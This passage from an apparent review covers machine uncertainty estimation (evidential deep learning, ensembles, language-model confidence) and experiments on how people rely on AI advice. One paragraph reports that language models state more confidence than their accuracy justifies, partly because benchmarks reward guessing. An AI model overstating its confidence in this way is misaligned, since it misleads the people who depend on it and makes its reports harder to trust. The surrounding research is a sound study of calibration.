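Here $b_k$ is the belief in class $k$ and $u$ is the uncertainty. The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1. The probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/S$. The numbers $\alpha_k$ also define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over all the possible sets of class probabilities, and a larger $S$ makes it narrower. With two classes, three outputs show what the method adds:

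| Evidence | $\alpha$ | $S$ | Beliefs | Probability of first class | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (18, 0) | (19, 1) | 20 | 0.9 and 0 | 95% | 0.1 |
| (9, 9) | (10, 10) | 20 | 0.45 and 0.45 | 50% | 0.1 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 and 0 | 50% | 1 |

A softmax classifier would output 50% for both of the last two cases. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) calls cases like (9, 9) "balanced and certain" and cases like (0, 0) "balanced and uncertain". Like the forecasts of the two people betting on a coin, they differ in how far new evidence would move them. Ten more observations of the first class would raise its predicted probability to 11/12 for (0, 0) but only to 20/30 for (9, 9).

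The two cases also call for different responses. With (9, 9), the system was trained on many similar cases with mixed outcomes, so a person should take its 50% seriously and would need a different kind of information to improve on it, such as a reading from a second sensor or a fact missing from the record. With (0, 0), the 50% is a default value with no evidence behind it, so the person should ignore it and judge the case without the system.

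Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Aware AI ML*, describe the ideal output as one that represents how much training data of each class lies near the new case. They acknowledge that this is hard because the network must learn a notion of "near" that ignores irrelevant differences, and must then estimate the evidence without stored training data to count.

### How the network learns to withhold evidence

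The training data contain labels but no evidence counts, so Sensoy and colleagues rely on the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For one example, with $y_k$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat p_k=\alpha_k/S$, it is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(y_k-\hat p_k)^2+\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}\right]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

The first term penalises wrong probabilities. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the first of two classes is correct, the loss without the last term is about 0.01 for evidence of (18, 0), 1.81 for (0, 18), and 0.67 for no evidence. A network that cannot distinguish the classes therefore has a lower average loss when it assigns no evidence than when it assigns strong evidence to one class and is often wrong.

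The last term penalizes evidence for the wrong classes by measuring how far that evidence moves the Dirichlet distribution from the uniform one, which represents complete uncertainty. Its weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, so that the network does not settle too early on the uniform distribution for difficult examples.

This penalty has an awkward effect on the second row of the table. Suppose the network has seen thousands of images of a kind that belongs to either class half the time. Without the penalty, (9, 9) has a loss of 0.52, lower than the 0.67 for (0, 0). At full weight, the penalty adds 1.40 to the loss for (9, 9) and nothing to that for (0, 0). The output with the lowest loss is then about 0.12 units of evidence for each class, which gives an uncertainty of 0.89. The network is thus trained to report almost as much uncertainty for a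 familiar but ambiguous image as it would with no evidence at all. Sensoy and colleagues want something like this, since they prefer the evidence to shrink to zero whenever the network cannot classify an example correctly. That is reasonable if the aim is to warn people of likely errors, but it blurs the distinction between ambiguity and ignorance that made the table attractive.

Another difficulty, reported in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023), is that evidential models cannot learn from training examples to which they assign no evidence.

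The original experiments were nevertheless encouraging. Sensoy and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. They also trained networks on five categories of photograph, including dogs and ships, and tested them on five others, including cats and aeroplanes. Any answer to the unfamiliar images would be wrong, so the ideal output was an even spread of probability over the known classes. The evidential network came closer to this than the alternatives, which included several Bayesian networks and an ensemble. It lost little or no accuracy on familiar images, scoring 99.3% on digits and 83% on the five photograph categories, where the best alternative scored 84%.

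To compare the methods fairly, the researchers scored each by the entropy of its class probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. Entropy is the same for (9, 9) and (0, 0). The experiments therefore show that the network spreads its probabilities more evenly when given letters, but not that its uncertainty $u$ distinguishes ignorance from ambiguity.

### Combining opinions

The beliefs and uncertainty come from subjective logic, a formalism developed by Audun Jøsang for reasoning with probabilities that are themselves uncertain. An opinion consists of a belief $b_k$ in each possible answer, an uncertainty $u$, and a base rate $a_k$, the probability assigned to answer $k$ without any evidence. The overall probability of answer $k$ is $b_k+a_k u$. Evidential networks normally use equal base rates. If an analyst knows that 80% of the vehicles in her area are trucks, she can use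 that figure as the base rate instead. The probability of "truck" then rises from 50% to 80% for an output of (0, 0), but only from 95% to 98% for (18, 0).

Fusion combines opinions from different sources. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) notes that there are several fusion rules, each suited to a different situation. Cumulative fusion adds the evidence of two sources and is appropriate when their evidence is independent. Averaging fusion takes the mean and, according to *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007), suits two observers who assessed the same evidence but may have interpreted it differently.

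Suppose the model has evidence (18, 0) for a truck, and the analyst has an opinion equivalent to (2, 6), or 30%. If she formed it from an informant's report, adding the evidence gives (20, 6), or 75% for a truck, with an uncertainty of 0.07. If she formed it by looking at the same photograph as the model, averaging the evidence gives (10, 3), or 73%, with an uncertainty of 0.13. If the model has no evidence, adding its (0, 0) to her (2, 6) leaves her opinion unchanged, whereas averaging the two probabilities, 50% and 30%, would move it to 40%.

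Subjective logic also lets an analyst discount a source according to how much she trusts it. If she gives the model half weight, she halves its beliefs of 0.9 and 0 and adds the remainder to its uncertainty, which rises from 0.1 to 0.55. The method is demanding because she must decide how many observations her hunch is worth and how much her evidence overlaps with the model's.

Kaplan and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented peacekeeping mission. A commander must choose one of three routes through a city, using attendance figures from civic centres and a camera in the marketplace. When the camera's network is confident that activity is normal, the uncertainty about the route past the market is 0.02. When the network has no evidence either way, the uncertainty rises to 0.13, and the system traces the increase to the camera, which helps the commander by showing him where to look.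 His staff watch the footage and find people performing a synchronised dance that the network was never trained to recognise. Experts tell him that two local tribes perform it before attacking a common enemy, so he orders a heavy escort. However, the example assumes that the network finds no evidence either way, and a real network might have confidently classified the dance as normal activity.

### Disagreement among several models

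Bayesian neural networks and ensembles estimate epistemic uncertainty from disagreement among models. A Bayesian neural network keeps a distribution over its parameters, from which one can draw many versions of the model. An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately, for example from different random starting points. The models should agree on the probabilities for a case if they have learned something real about it, but they may disagree if the training data didn't determine those probabilities.

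The usual way to measure this uses entropy. For probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ it is $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for a 50/50 split between two. With $\bar p$ for the average of the members' predictions,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[H(p)]}_{\text{expected entropy}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

The expected entropy is the average entropy of the individual members' predictions and represents aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting it from the total predictive entropy gives the mutual information, which represents epistemic uncertainty.

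If both members of a two-member ensemble predict 50/50, their average is 50/50 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information, which measures their disagreement, is 0. If one member instead assigns probability 1 to the first class and the other assigns probability 1 to the second, the average and the total stay the same, but each member's entropy is 0 and all of the uncertainty is epistemic. When the members disagree like this, someone with relevant knowledge might be able to settle which of them is right.

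The split is less clean between these extremes. One can apply the same formula to a Dirichlet distribution by treating every set of probabilities in it as a possible member. For (9, 9) the mutual information is appropriately low, at 0.04 bits. For (0, 0) it is only 0.28 bits, and the formula attributes the other 0.72 to chance, although the system has no evidence that chance plays any part. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, mention that other researchers have questioned whether total uncertainty can be split into a sum of these two parts.

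Measuring disagreement also takes more computation, since the system has to run several models, or one model several times, for each input. An evidential network needs only one run, which is an advantage on the low-power devices of the coalition scenario. An ensemble gives a warning only if its members disagree, so networks that all learned to recognise vehicles by camouflage may well agree about vehicle C and all be wrong.

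### What the evidence number measures

Several critics have shown that a trained network's evidence is not a count of similar cases, though it is natural to read the evidence in the two-class table that way.

A network can learn probabilities from labels because the right loss is lowest on average when the probabilities are accurate. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out that ignorance has no such training signal, since the labels show what the vehicle was but not how unsure the network should have been. If the loss is averaged over a distribution of possible probabilities, as in evidential learning, then for the usual losses a spread-out distribution never does better than one concentrated on its mean. For example, after two coin tosses, one of them heads, the loss is lowest when the network is completely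 certain that the coin is fair.

A penalty like the one described above prevents this, but then its weight determines the uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues simulated tosses of a fair coin and measured the uncertainty on a scale from 0 (certain) to about 10 (completely uncertain). After ten tosses, it was 0 with a weight of 0.00001, 7.4 with a weight of 0.1, and almost 10 with a weight of 10. More tosses reduced it, but after 100,000 it was still 1.6 with the middle weight and 4.9 with the largest. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) say that the proofs in the 2022 paper contain an error, but their own analysis supports the same worry.

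They show that for several popular variants of the method, training pushes the network towards a fixed target:

$$\alpha_k = 1+\nu\,\eta_k,$$

where $\eta_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ for the given input and $\nu$ is one divided by the penalty weight. With two classes and $\nu=18$, the target is (19, 1) when the first class is certain and (10, 10) when the case is a toss-up. These are the first two rows of the table, with an uncertainty of 0.1. The size of the training set does not appear in the formula. If the developer changes $\nu$ to 198, the uncertainty falls to 0.01 without a single new image. The result describes an ideally flexible network with unlimited data, and for squared-error losses the target has no such simple form. But when Shen and colleagues trained real networks on more and more data, accuracy rose while the estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

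To test evidential networks' uncertainty estimates, Jürgens and colleagues generated 100 training sets from the same source, trained an ordinary network on each, and measured how much the predictions varied. This variation is a reasonable standard for how much a network's predictions depend on its particular training set. The evidential networks' estimates differed substantially from it, especially where there were no training data. Jürgens and colleagues liken the penalty to an uncertainty budget, in which the developer fixes the total and the network distributes it over the training examples.

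The best defense of evidential learning is that many uses need only a ranking. An analyst with 500 images and time to inspect 20 wants to see the most unfamiliar ones first, and does not care whether the top score is 0.9 or 0.09. The critics largely accept this. Shen and colleagues find that the methods can detect out-of-distribution inputs and closely resemble an existing kind of detector that is not claimed to measure ignorance. They also find that detection improves as the penalty weight gets smaller, which suggests that developers who tune for detection will make the scores even harder to interpret.

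A coalition analyst who receives single outputs from many services needs more than a ranking. An uncertainty of 0.3 may be alarming from one partner's network but routine from another's, because the developers chose different weights. She would need to know how each service's scores are distributed on familiar images and how often it errs at each level, but the 2020 proposal was intended to work without that kind of track record.

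In *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) try to repair the method by dropping both the variance term and the penalty. They argue that the variance term encourages overconfidence because it rewards unlimited evidence, and that the penalty destroys information about how much evidence there is. Their version performs better on standard tests, but it replaces $K$ in the uncertainty formula with an adjustable number, so the developer still influences how much uncertainty the system reports.

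Shen and colleagues' own fix again uses disagreement between networks. They train several networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The uncertainty now measures how much the answer would have varied with different training data, and it falls as data accumulate. The method was the best or nearly the best at detecting unfamiliar images and at flagging errors. Training takes longer, but the finished system still runs only once per image. This looks like the most promising version for a shared model of machine uncertainty, because a developer can explain to users what the number means.

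### Uncertainty in language models

A chatbot does not choose from a fixed list of classes, so it is not obvious what the evidence should be assigned to. Developers and researchers mostly use three other signals.

The first is the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability that the model writes that exact answer, not the probability that the answer is true. If a model would write "Paris" 60% of the time and "It's Paris" 35% of the time, it gives the same answer 95% of the time, but neither string's probability shows this. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that training on human preferences and the way software selects tokens often distort these probabilities.

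Another approach is to ask the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and see how well they agree. Grouping by meaning keeps differences in wording from counting as disagreement, but the method takes more computation. Agreement also doesn't show that an answer is correct, because a model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it consistently. The method also assumes that the model's random choices reflect what it has learned. Hu and colleagues describe models that correctly give a coin's probability of heads as 70% but do not produce heads at that rate when asked to simulate it.

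Finally, one can ask the model how confident it is, but the confidence it reports tends to be too high. Hu and colleagues cite results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where every model in the original study reported more confidence than its accuracy justified. They partly attribute this to tests that give points for right answers and none for admitting ignorance, which rewards guessing. How people interpret the model's wording is a separate problem.

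None of these signals reliably separates the last two rows of the table. A model asked ten times for an obscure politician's year of birth may give five different years because it has not learned the correct one, but it may also give five different titles when asked ten times for a good novel, because there are many good novels. The disagreement looks the same in both cases, so a person has to understand the question to interpret it.

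*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews earlier studies of how well these signals pick out wrong answers, and reports AUCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Agreement between repeated answers had an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.68 and 0.72 when writing biographies. At these values, a randomly chosen wrong answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen right one about a quarter of the time.

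Yona and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how many correct answers a model loses through abstention, which means withholding its least confident answers. The simulated model has well-calibrated confidence, is wrong on 25% of questions, and abstains until its error rate falls to 5%. With an AUC of 0.71, it must withhold 52% of its correct answers, or 39 of the 75 it would have given per 100 questions. With an AUC of 0.85, it loses about 28%, or 21 correct answers, and the loss drops below 5% only when the AUC reaches 0.95. These figures also depend on the simulated distribution of confidence, so they indicate the size of the problem but are not a forecast for any product.

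In a team, when the system withholds an answer, the question goes to a person. Withholding 39 correct answers takes some of her time if she can check them quickly, but if she asked the system because she had no means of finding out for herself, she loses those answers. Yona and colleagues prefer a third option, in which the model gives its answer but words it to reflect how likely it would be to answer differently if asked again. This keeps the correct answers available, but it does not raise the AUC, and the person still has to decide which hedged answers to believe.

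Yona and colleagues suspect that the limit may be fundamental, because models have improved mainly by learning more facts and much less by learning where their knowledge ends. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The AUC figures for named models come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, which are several generations behind the models of late 2026. Yona and colleagues cite some studies in which models express their confidence better when they reason at length before answering, and others in which they make more false statements and abstain less often. How much a model must withhold to meet an error target also depends on how often it is wrong to begin with. A model that already errs on only 5% of a user's questions meets the 5% target without withholding anything. A newer model may therefore need far fewer warnings on easy questions, while its users still have little help spotting the errors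 that remain.

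## Income prediction and the problem of shared errors

Showing people a system's confidence improves their decisions only if they act on it and have a better alternative when confidence is low. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran an early test of both conditions in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Their participants judged whether a person earned over $50,000 a year, with help from a model that was right about 84% of the time.

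### Showing the model's confidence

The 72 participants in the first experiment came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They worked from 1994 census records, each showing eight attributes such as age, occupation and years of education. Few of them would have known much about predicting incomes, so the researchers printed a number beside each attribute, showing how many people in 10 with that attribute earned over $50,000. The number for executives and managers was 5. Participants had to work out how to combine the eight numbers. They practised on 20 records and then judged 40 more, gaining 5 cents for each correct final answer and losing 2 cents for each wrong one.

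For each record, participants gave their own answer, saw some information from the model, and then chose whether to submit their own answer or the model's. The researchers varied three things, which made eight conditions with nine people in each. Half the participants saw the model's confidence, worded as "correct N times out of 10" on similar people. Half saw the model's prediction, while the others had to choose without seeing it. Half worked with a model that ignored marital status, the most important attribute, and knew that they had this information and the model did not.

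To get enough difficult cases, the researchers drew eight records from each of five bands of model confidence, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. The model was right on 75% of these records, as expected for well-calibrated confidence spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Participants' own answers were right 65% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues measured trust by behaviour. The switch percentage is the share of disagreements in which a participant adopted the model's answer. Where the prediction was hidden, it is the share of all cases the participant handed over to the model. The agreement percentage is the share of all cases in which the final answer matched the model's. This measure is weaker because it includes cases in which the participant and the model agreed from the start. Both percentages measure reliance rather than trust level.

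Participants who saw the model's confidence switched to its answer much more often when that confidence was above 80%, and slightly less often when it was below 60%. Participants who did not see it switched at about the same rate whatever the model's confidence, so they had not learned to recognise the model's weak cases. The pattern was just as strong when participants had to decide whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its prediction.

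But the confidence display did not make final decisions more accurate. The researchers had also expected people helped by the model to be more accurate than the model alone when its confidence was low, but these people were not.

### Showing the model's reasons

The second experiment replaced the confidence figure with a bar chart explaining how much each attribute had pushed the prediction above or below $50,000. The researchers calculated these contributions with the Shapley method, a standard way of dividing a prediction among its inputs. Nine new participants saw the chart, and the researchers compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that had seen the model's confidence and one that had seen only its predictions.

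The explanations had no perceivable effect on trust calibration. People who saw them switched about as often when the model's confidence was high as when it was low, much like the group that saw only predictions. Accuracy was, if anything, slightly lower with explanations.

In principle, people could have inferred the model's confidence from the charts, since the bars favoring each outcome nearly cancelled out when confidence was low. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people without training in machine learning instead checked whether the main reason looked sensible. Marital status was often the main reason, and it looks equally sensible whether the model's confidence is 95% or 55%.

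These samples are small. A comparison between two groups of nine has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large. The second experiment therefore shows that this chart did not work nearly as well as a plain confidence figure, but it cannot rule out a moderate benefit from the chart. It also provides little evidence about other kinds of explanation.

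### Why better reliance did not mean better decisions

Participants were less accurate than the model in every confidence band, although the gap was smaller where the model was unsure. The same records were hard for both. Suppose that in the lowest band the model is right 55% of the time and people are right 53% of the time. Someone who keeps her own answer because the model is unsure will still be wrong almost half the time.

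*Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes when a person should accept a model's answer. For a person with a given level of confidence, there may be a switch-point, a level of model confidence at which the two are equally accurate. She should keep her own answer below that point and accept the model's above it. If the model is more accurate than she is at every level of its confidence, there is no switch-point and she should always accept its answer. The team's accuracy then equals the model's, however well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. On average, Zhang's participants were in this position. Some may have had good reason to be sure about particular records, but they did not report their confidence, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have known when to overrule the model.

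Calibrated reliance could still have helped at the top of the scale, where people switched more often and the model was usually right, but the possible gain was small because people and the model seldom disagreed there. Suppose, for example, that in the top band the model is right 95% of the time and people 80%, with independent errors. Only the model is right in 19% of cases, and only the person in 4%. If the display raises the rate of switching from 50% to 80%, accuracy in that band rises by $0.3 \times (0.19-0.04)$, or 4.5 percentage points, which is less than one point when averaged over all five bands. With 36 people on each side of the comparison and 40 judgements each, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 1.5 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of this size.

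The same problem appeared when participants had information the model lacked. That information was marital status, the most important attribute, but leaving it out lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, presumably because the remaining attributes carried most of the same information. Knowing it therefore gave participants very little advantage over the model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that confidence displays might improve decisions where the person and the model have different knowledge and so make different errors.

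### Combining two opinions

How much a second opinion is worth depends on how much of its evidence is new. Take a question with two possible answers that are equally likely at the start. If a person gives one answer probability $p_H$ and the AI gives it $p_A$, and their evidence is independent, the probability $p$ that both opinions together justify satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{p_H}{1-p_H}+\ln\frac{p_A}{1-p_A}.$$

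Each term is a log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. A confidence of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Two independent opinions at 80% that agree give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. Two independent judges who are each right 80% of the time are both right in 64 cases out of 100 and both wrong in 4, so when they agree they are right in 64 cases out of 68, which is also 94%.

If the second opinion is only another reading of the same evidence, it adds nothing, so the answer stays at 80%. For example, a doctor and a model that both rely on the same shadow on an X-ray share one piece of evidence.

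When the two answers are not equally likely at the start, both opinions already include the starting odds, so combining them requires removing one copy to avoid counting those odds twice. Suppose a quarter of people earn over $50,000, and a person and a model, using independent evidence, both estimate a 50% chance that someone does. Each one's evidence has tripled the odds, from 1:3 to 1:1. Together, the two sets of evidence raise the odds to 3:1, or 75%, although neither estimate alone is above 50%.

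Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out what happens between complete independence and complete repetition. They treat evidence as a collection of cues, such as the relevant principles in a physics problem or familiar patterns from earlier ones. The overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Each party also has a capability $\tau$, which grows with the number of its cues and makes it right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{\tau/2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. An ideal reasoner multiplies the person's log-odds by $w_H$ and the AI's by $w_A$ before adding them:

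$$w_H=\frac{\tau_H-\lambda\tau_A}{\tau_H-\lambda^2\tau_A},\qquad w_A=\frac{\tau_H(1-\lambda)}{\tau_H-\lambda^2\tau_A}.$$

When the two are equally capable, both weights equal $1/(1+\lambda)$. If each is 80% confident in the same answer, their combined confidence should be 94% when they share no cues, 86% when they share half, and 80% when they share all of them.

### Counting the same evidence twice

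A worker who overlooks the overlap adds the two log-odds as if they were independent, an error called correlation neglect. Kong and colleagues combine this error with a second tendency, giving the AI's information too much or too little weight. When neglect is complete, the worker decides by the sign of $\ell_H+\beta\ell_A$, where $\ell_H$ and $\ell_A$ are the two log-odds and $\beta$ is the weight. They call $\beta$ trust, but it is closer to reliance because it describes what the worker does with the AI's information.

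Depending on the overlap, the weight and the AI's capability, one of three arrangements is the most accurate. In the region of complementarity, the team beats both of its members. In the region of impairment, the person would do better alone. In the region of automation, the AI would. For a worker who is right 76% of the time alone and overlooks the overlap completely, their formulas put the boundaries at these levels of AI accuracy:

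| Share of the AI's cues the worker already has | Weight on the AI | Impairment if AI accuracy is below | Automation if AI accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | full | never | 81.6% |
| 50% | half | never | 80.0% |
| 90% | full | 73.6% | 76.8% |
| 90% | half | 70.8% | 76.6% |

With 90% overlap, the team is the best choice only when the AI's accuracy is close to the worker's own. A weaker AI mostly repeats part of what she already knows, and she counts that part twice. A much stronger AI would do better without her, because she dilutes its evidence with her own. An ideal reasoner would never be in the region of impairment and would at worst equal the AI alone, so in this model both kinds of failure come from how people combine information.

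Undertrust can offset double counting. For the same worker, with 90% overlap and an AI that is right 69% of the time, giving the AI's information full weight lowers her accuracy from 76.0% to 75.3%. Giving it a quarter of that weight instead raises her accuracy from 76.0% to 76.1%, about the same as an ideal reasoner would achieve. Kong and colleagues conclude that encouraging people to give AI information its full weight can be a mistake when much of that information is redundant.

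The offset works less well when the worker and the AI disagree. Suppose they are equally capable and share half their cues. If both are 80% confident in the same answer, a worker who ignores the overlap but gives the AI one third of full weight arrives at the correct combined confidence, 86%. If they choose different answers, an ideal reasoner would side with whichever is more confident, but this worker, at 80%, would change her mind only if the AI's confidence exceeded 98.5%.

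Impairment is also mild in this model. At full weight, the worker who is right 76% of the time can lose at most about 1.3 points of accuracy through double counting. When she and the AI agree, double counting doesn't change her answer but makes her more confident in it, which may matter more in practice. A radiologist who believes a diagnosis is 94% certain when the evidence supports 80% may not order the test that would have corrected it. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, describes an interface that could help. When a radiologist is likely to take the AI's agreement as confirmation, the interface would show the model's uncertainty and suggest looking for other information.

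### Estimates from ChatBench

Kong and colleagues applied their framework to ChatBench, an existing study in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from a chatbot. Each worker had either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. They analyzed 2,199 cases in which a worker answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw a definite recommendation and answered again.

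Help from a chatbot raised workers' accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%, but they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight an ideal reasoner would have given it (estimated $\beta$ = 0.285). GPT-4o fell in the region of automation because it was right 88.4% of the time alone, while workers using it were right 85.1% of the time. Llama was on the boundary, with 78.7% accuracy alone and 79.5% with workers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

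Double counting played little part in these results. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and was highest in mathematics, at about 20%. The data ruled out complete correlation neglect but could not show how much of the overlap workers allowed for. The evidence for correlation neglect in real decisions is stronger in radiology. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and overlooked how much the predictions depended on the same information as their own judgements.

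Kong and colleagues simulated a rule for resolving disagreements between worker and AI, to see what better trust calibration could achieve. The rule chose the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, it followed the AI in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points, to 87.7%. Accepting every GPT-4o answer would have raised accuracy by 3.3 points. The rule's benefit in this case came mostly from following a strong model more often, not from identifying when to reject its answers.

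With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. The workers could read the chatbot's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers. With a weak model, this judgement helped more than using confidence optimally.

The estimate that workers gave the AI's evidence a quarter of the rational weight may also overstate their undertrust. The researchers measured that evidence by running each model up to 50 times on the same question and recording how often it was right. If a model was right in 49 of 50 runs, the rational odds on its answer were 49 to 1, but the worker saw only one conversation, not the record. Someone who doesn't know how reliable an answer is should give it less weight than someone who does, so some of the workers' caution may have been reasonable. Better information about the model's reliability might reduce undertrust more effectively than advice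 to trust the model more.

### Averaging

People do not seem to add log-odds when they take advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 89 people estimated the shares of blue and orange in a flickering display. After each estimate, participants usually received a recommendation from the computer and could revise their answer, and then they saw the true figure. The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the recommendation. It is 0 if they keep their original estimate, 0.5 if they move halfway, and 1 if they adopt the recommendation.

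Most participants moved a fairly constant fraction of the way toward the advice, however far it was from their first estimate. Straightforward averaging best described 77 of the 89 participants in at least one of the two phases with accurate advice, and 36 in both. When the advice was surprising, few participants consistently doubted themselves and none consistently doubted the machine.

The weight people gave the advice depended on its quality. In the first phase, recommendations fell within 1.5 percentage points of the truth, and the average weight was 0.57. In the second, they fell within 10 points, and the weight dropped to 0.32. When the advice became accurate again, the weight rose only to 0.46, and people's final estimates were worse than in the first phase.

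The computer generated its recommendations at random around the true value, so its errors were independent of the participants' errors. If the participants' errors followed a bell curve, the best weight for the advice was about 0.95 when it was accurate and 0.29 when it was poor. By this standard, participants gave poor advice about the right weight and accurate advice far too little, even with feedback after every judgement.

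These results concern estimates of a quantity, where a weighted average is the correct way to combine two independent readings. Averaging is the wrong method for probabilities. Someone who averages two independent opinions of 80% gets 80%, although together they support 94%. If both opinions rest on the same evidence, 80% is the right figure, but she reaches it by luck. Love and colleagues did not test probabilities, so their study only suggests that people might average them too.

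Shared errors reduce the benefit of combining quantities too. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the expected squared error of a person who treats overlapping estimates as independent:

$$\frac{1}{T}+\frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2},$$

where $\tau$ now stands for the precision of an estimate and $T$ is the total precision of the person's information, the AI's and any prior knowledge. Suppose the person and the AI are equally precise, there is no prior knowledge, and the person's squared error alone is 1. Combining the estimates reduces it to 0.5 if they share no evidence and to 0.75 if half the AI's evidence is shared, and leaves it at 1 if all of it is. If the AI is half as precise as the person and completely redundant, the error rises to 1.11.

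### The limits of combining answers

No method of choosing between two answers can help when both are wrong. Suppose a person is right 65% of the time and a model 75%, as in the income experiment. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in about 9% of cases, so a method that always chose the right answer when either had it would be 91% accurate. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in about 19% of cases, and the same method would be only 81% accurate. Real methods are less accurate because they rely on confidence to estimate which answer is right.

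Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that above a certain correlation between errors, no method that uses only the two members' answers and confidence levels can beat the better member. When errors are highly correlated, both members tend to be close to guessing in the cases where they still disagree, so their confidence no longer helps to choose between their answers.

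They tested the idea on 4,000 pairings of a person with an image classifier. In pairs below the threshold, the best combination beat the better member by 4.2 percentage points on average. In pairs above it, the gain was 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Gains were also larger when one party's confidence was much better than the other's at separating right answers from wrong ones. The third of pairs with the largest difference gained 5.8 points, and the third with the smallest gained 2.1 points.

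The threshold is less secure than these comparisons. The published formula is an approximation for two parties who are barely better than guessing, and in that case the threshold is near their accuracy. The paper also assumes this holds for two parties who are each right 80% of the time, and so gives a threshold of 0.8. But the formula gives 3.2 for that case, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The data support the more modest claim that teams gain less when their members make the same mistakes.

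The result also does not cover discussion. A doctor and a chatbot that exchange reasons may reach an answer neither gave at first, and the ChatBench workers who judged Llama's reasoning were already doing more than combining two numbers.

Guo, Wu and Yiu offer shared errors as an explanation for the poor record of human-AI teams. They cite Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which these teams did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. A reanalysis described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) finds that result too pessimistic, so researchers explaining why teams fail should not assume the failure rate is fixed.

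### Later trials of displayed uncertainty

Marusich and colleagues tested a display of uncertainty that did improve decisions, in a larger trial that drew partly on the same census data as the income experiment. Each group had about 150 people. Those who saw the display made better decisions than those who saw the prediction alone, though the difference was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.049$). Their confidence in their own decisions also matched their accuracy better.

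A second experiment with 600 people compared four ways of showing the uncertainty. Participants saw either a single probability or a range of probabilities, displayed as a needle on a dial or as a pattern of dots. The format made no detectable difference to accuracy, so for simple choices between two options, designers may gain less from refining the display than from improving the estimate it shows.

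The improvement was not complementarity, because few people were more accurate than the AI. Only 2 of 150 people who saw just its predictions were, compared with 7 of 148 who also saw its uncertainty. In the second experiment, 34 of 600 people were more accurate than the AI. Marusich and colleagues think the likely reason is that the people and the AI had identical information. Higher accuracy in such a task also does not show that people became better at spotting the AI's errors, because they may just have accepted more answers from a system that was better than they were.

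An experiment on apartment rents gives some reason to suspect this. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020) asked 95 people, mostly students and researchers, to estimate rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before and after seeing a model's prediction. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a curve showing its uncertainty. The curve was narrow for some participants and wide for others, and for one group it had two peaks with the prediction in the valley between them.

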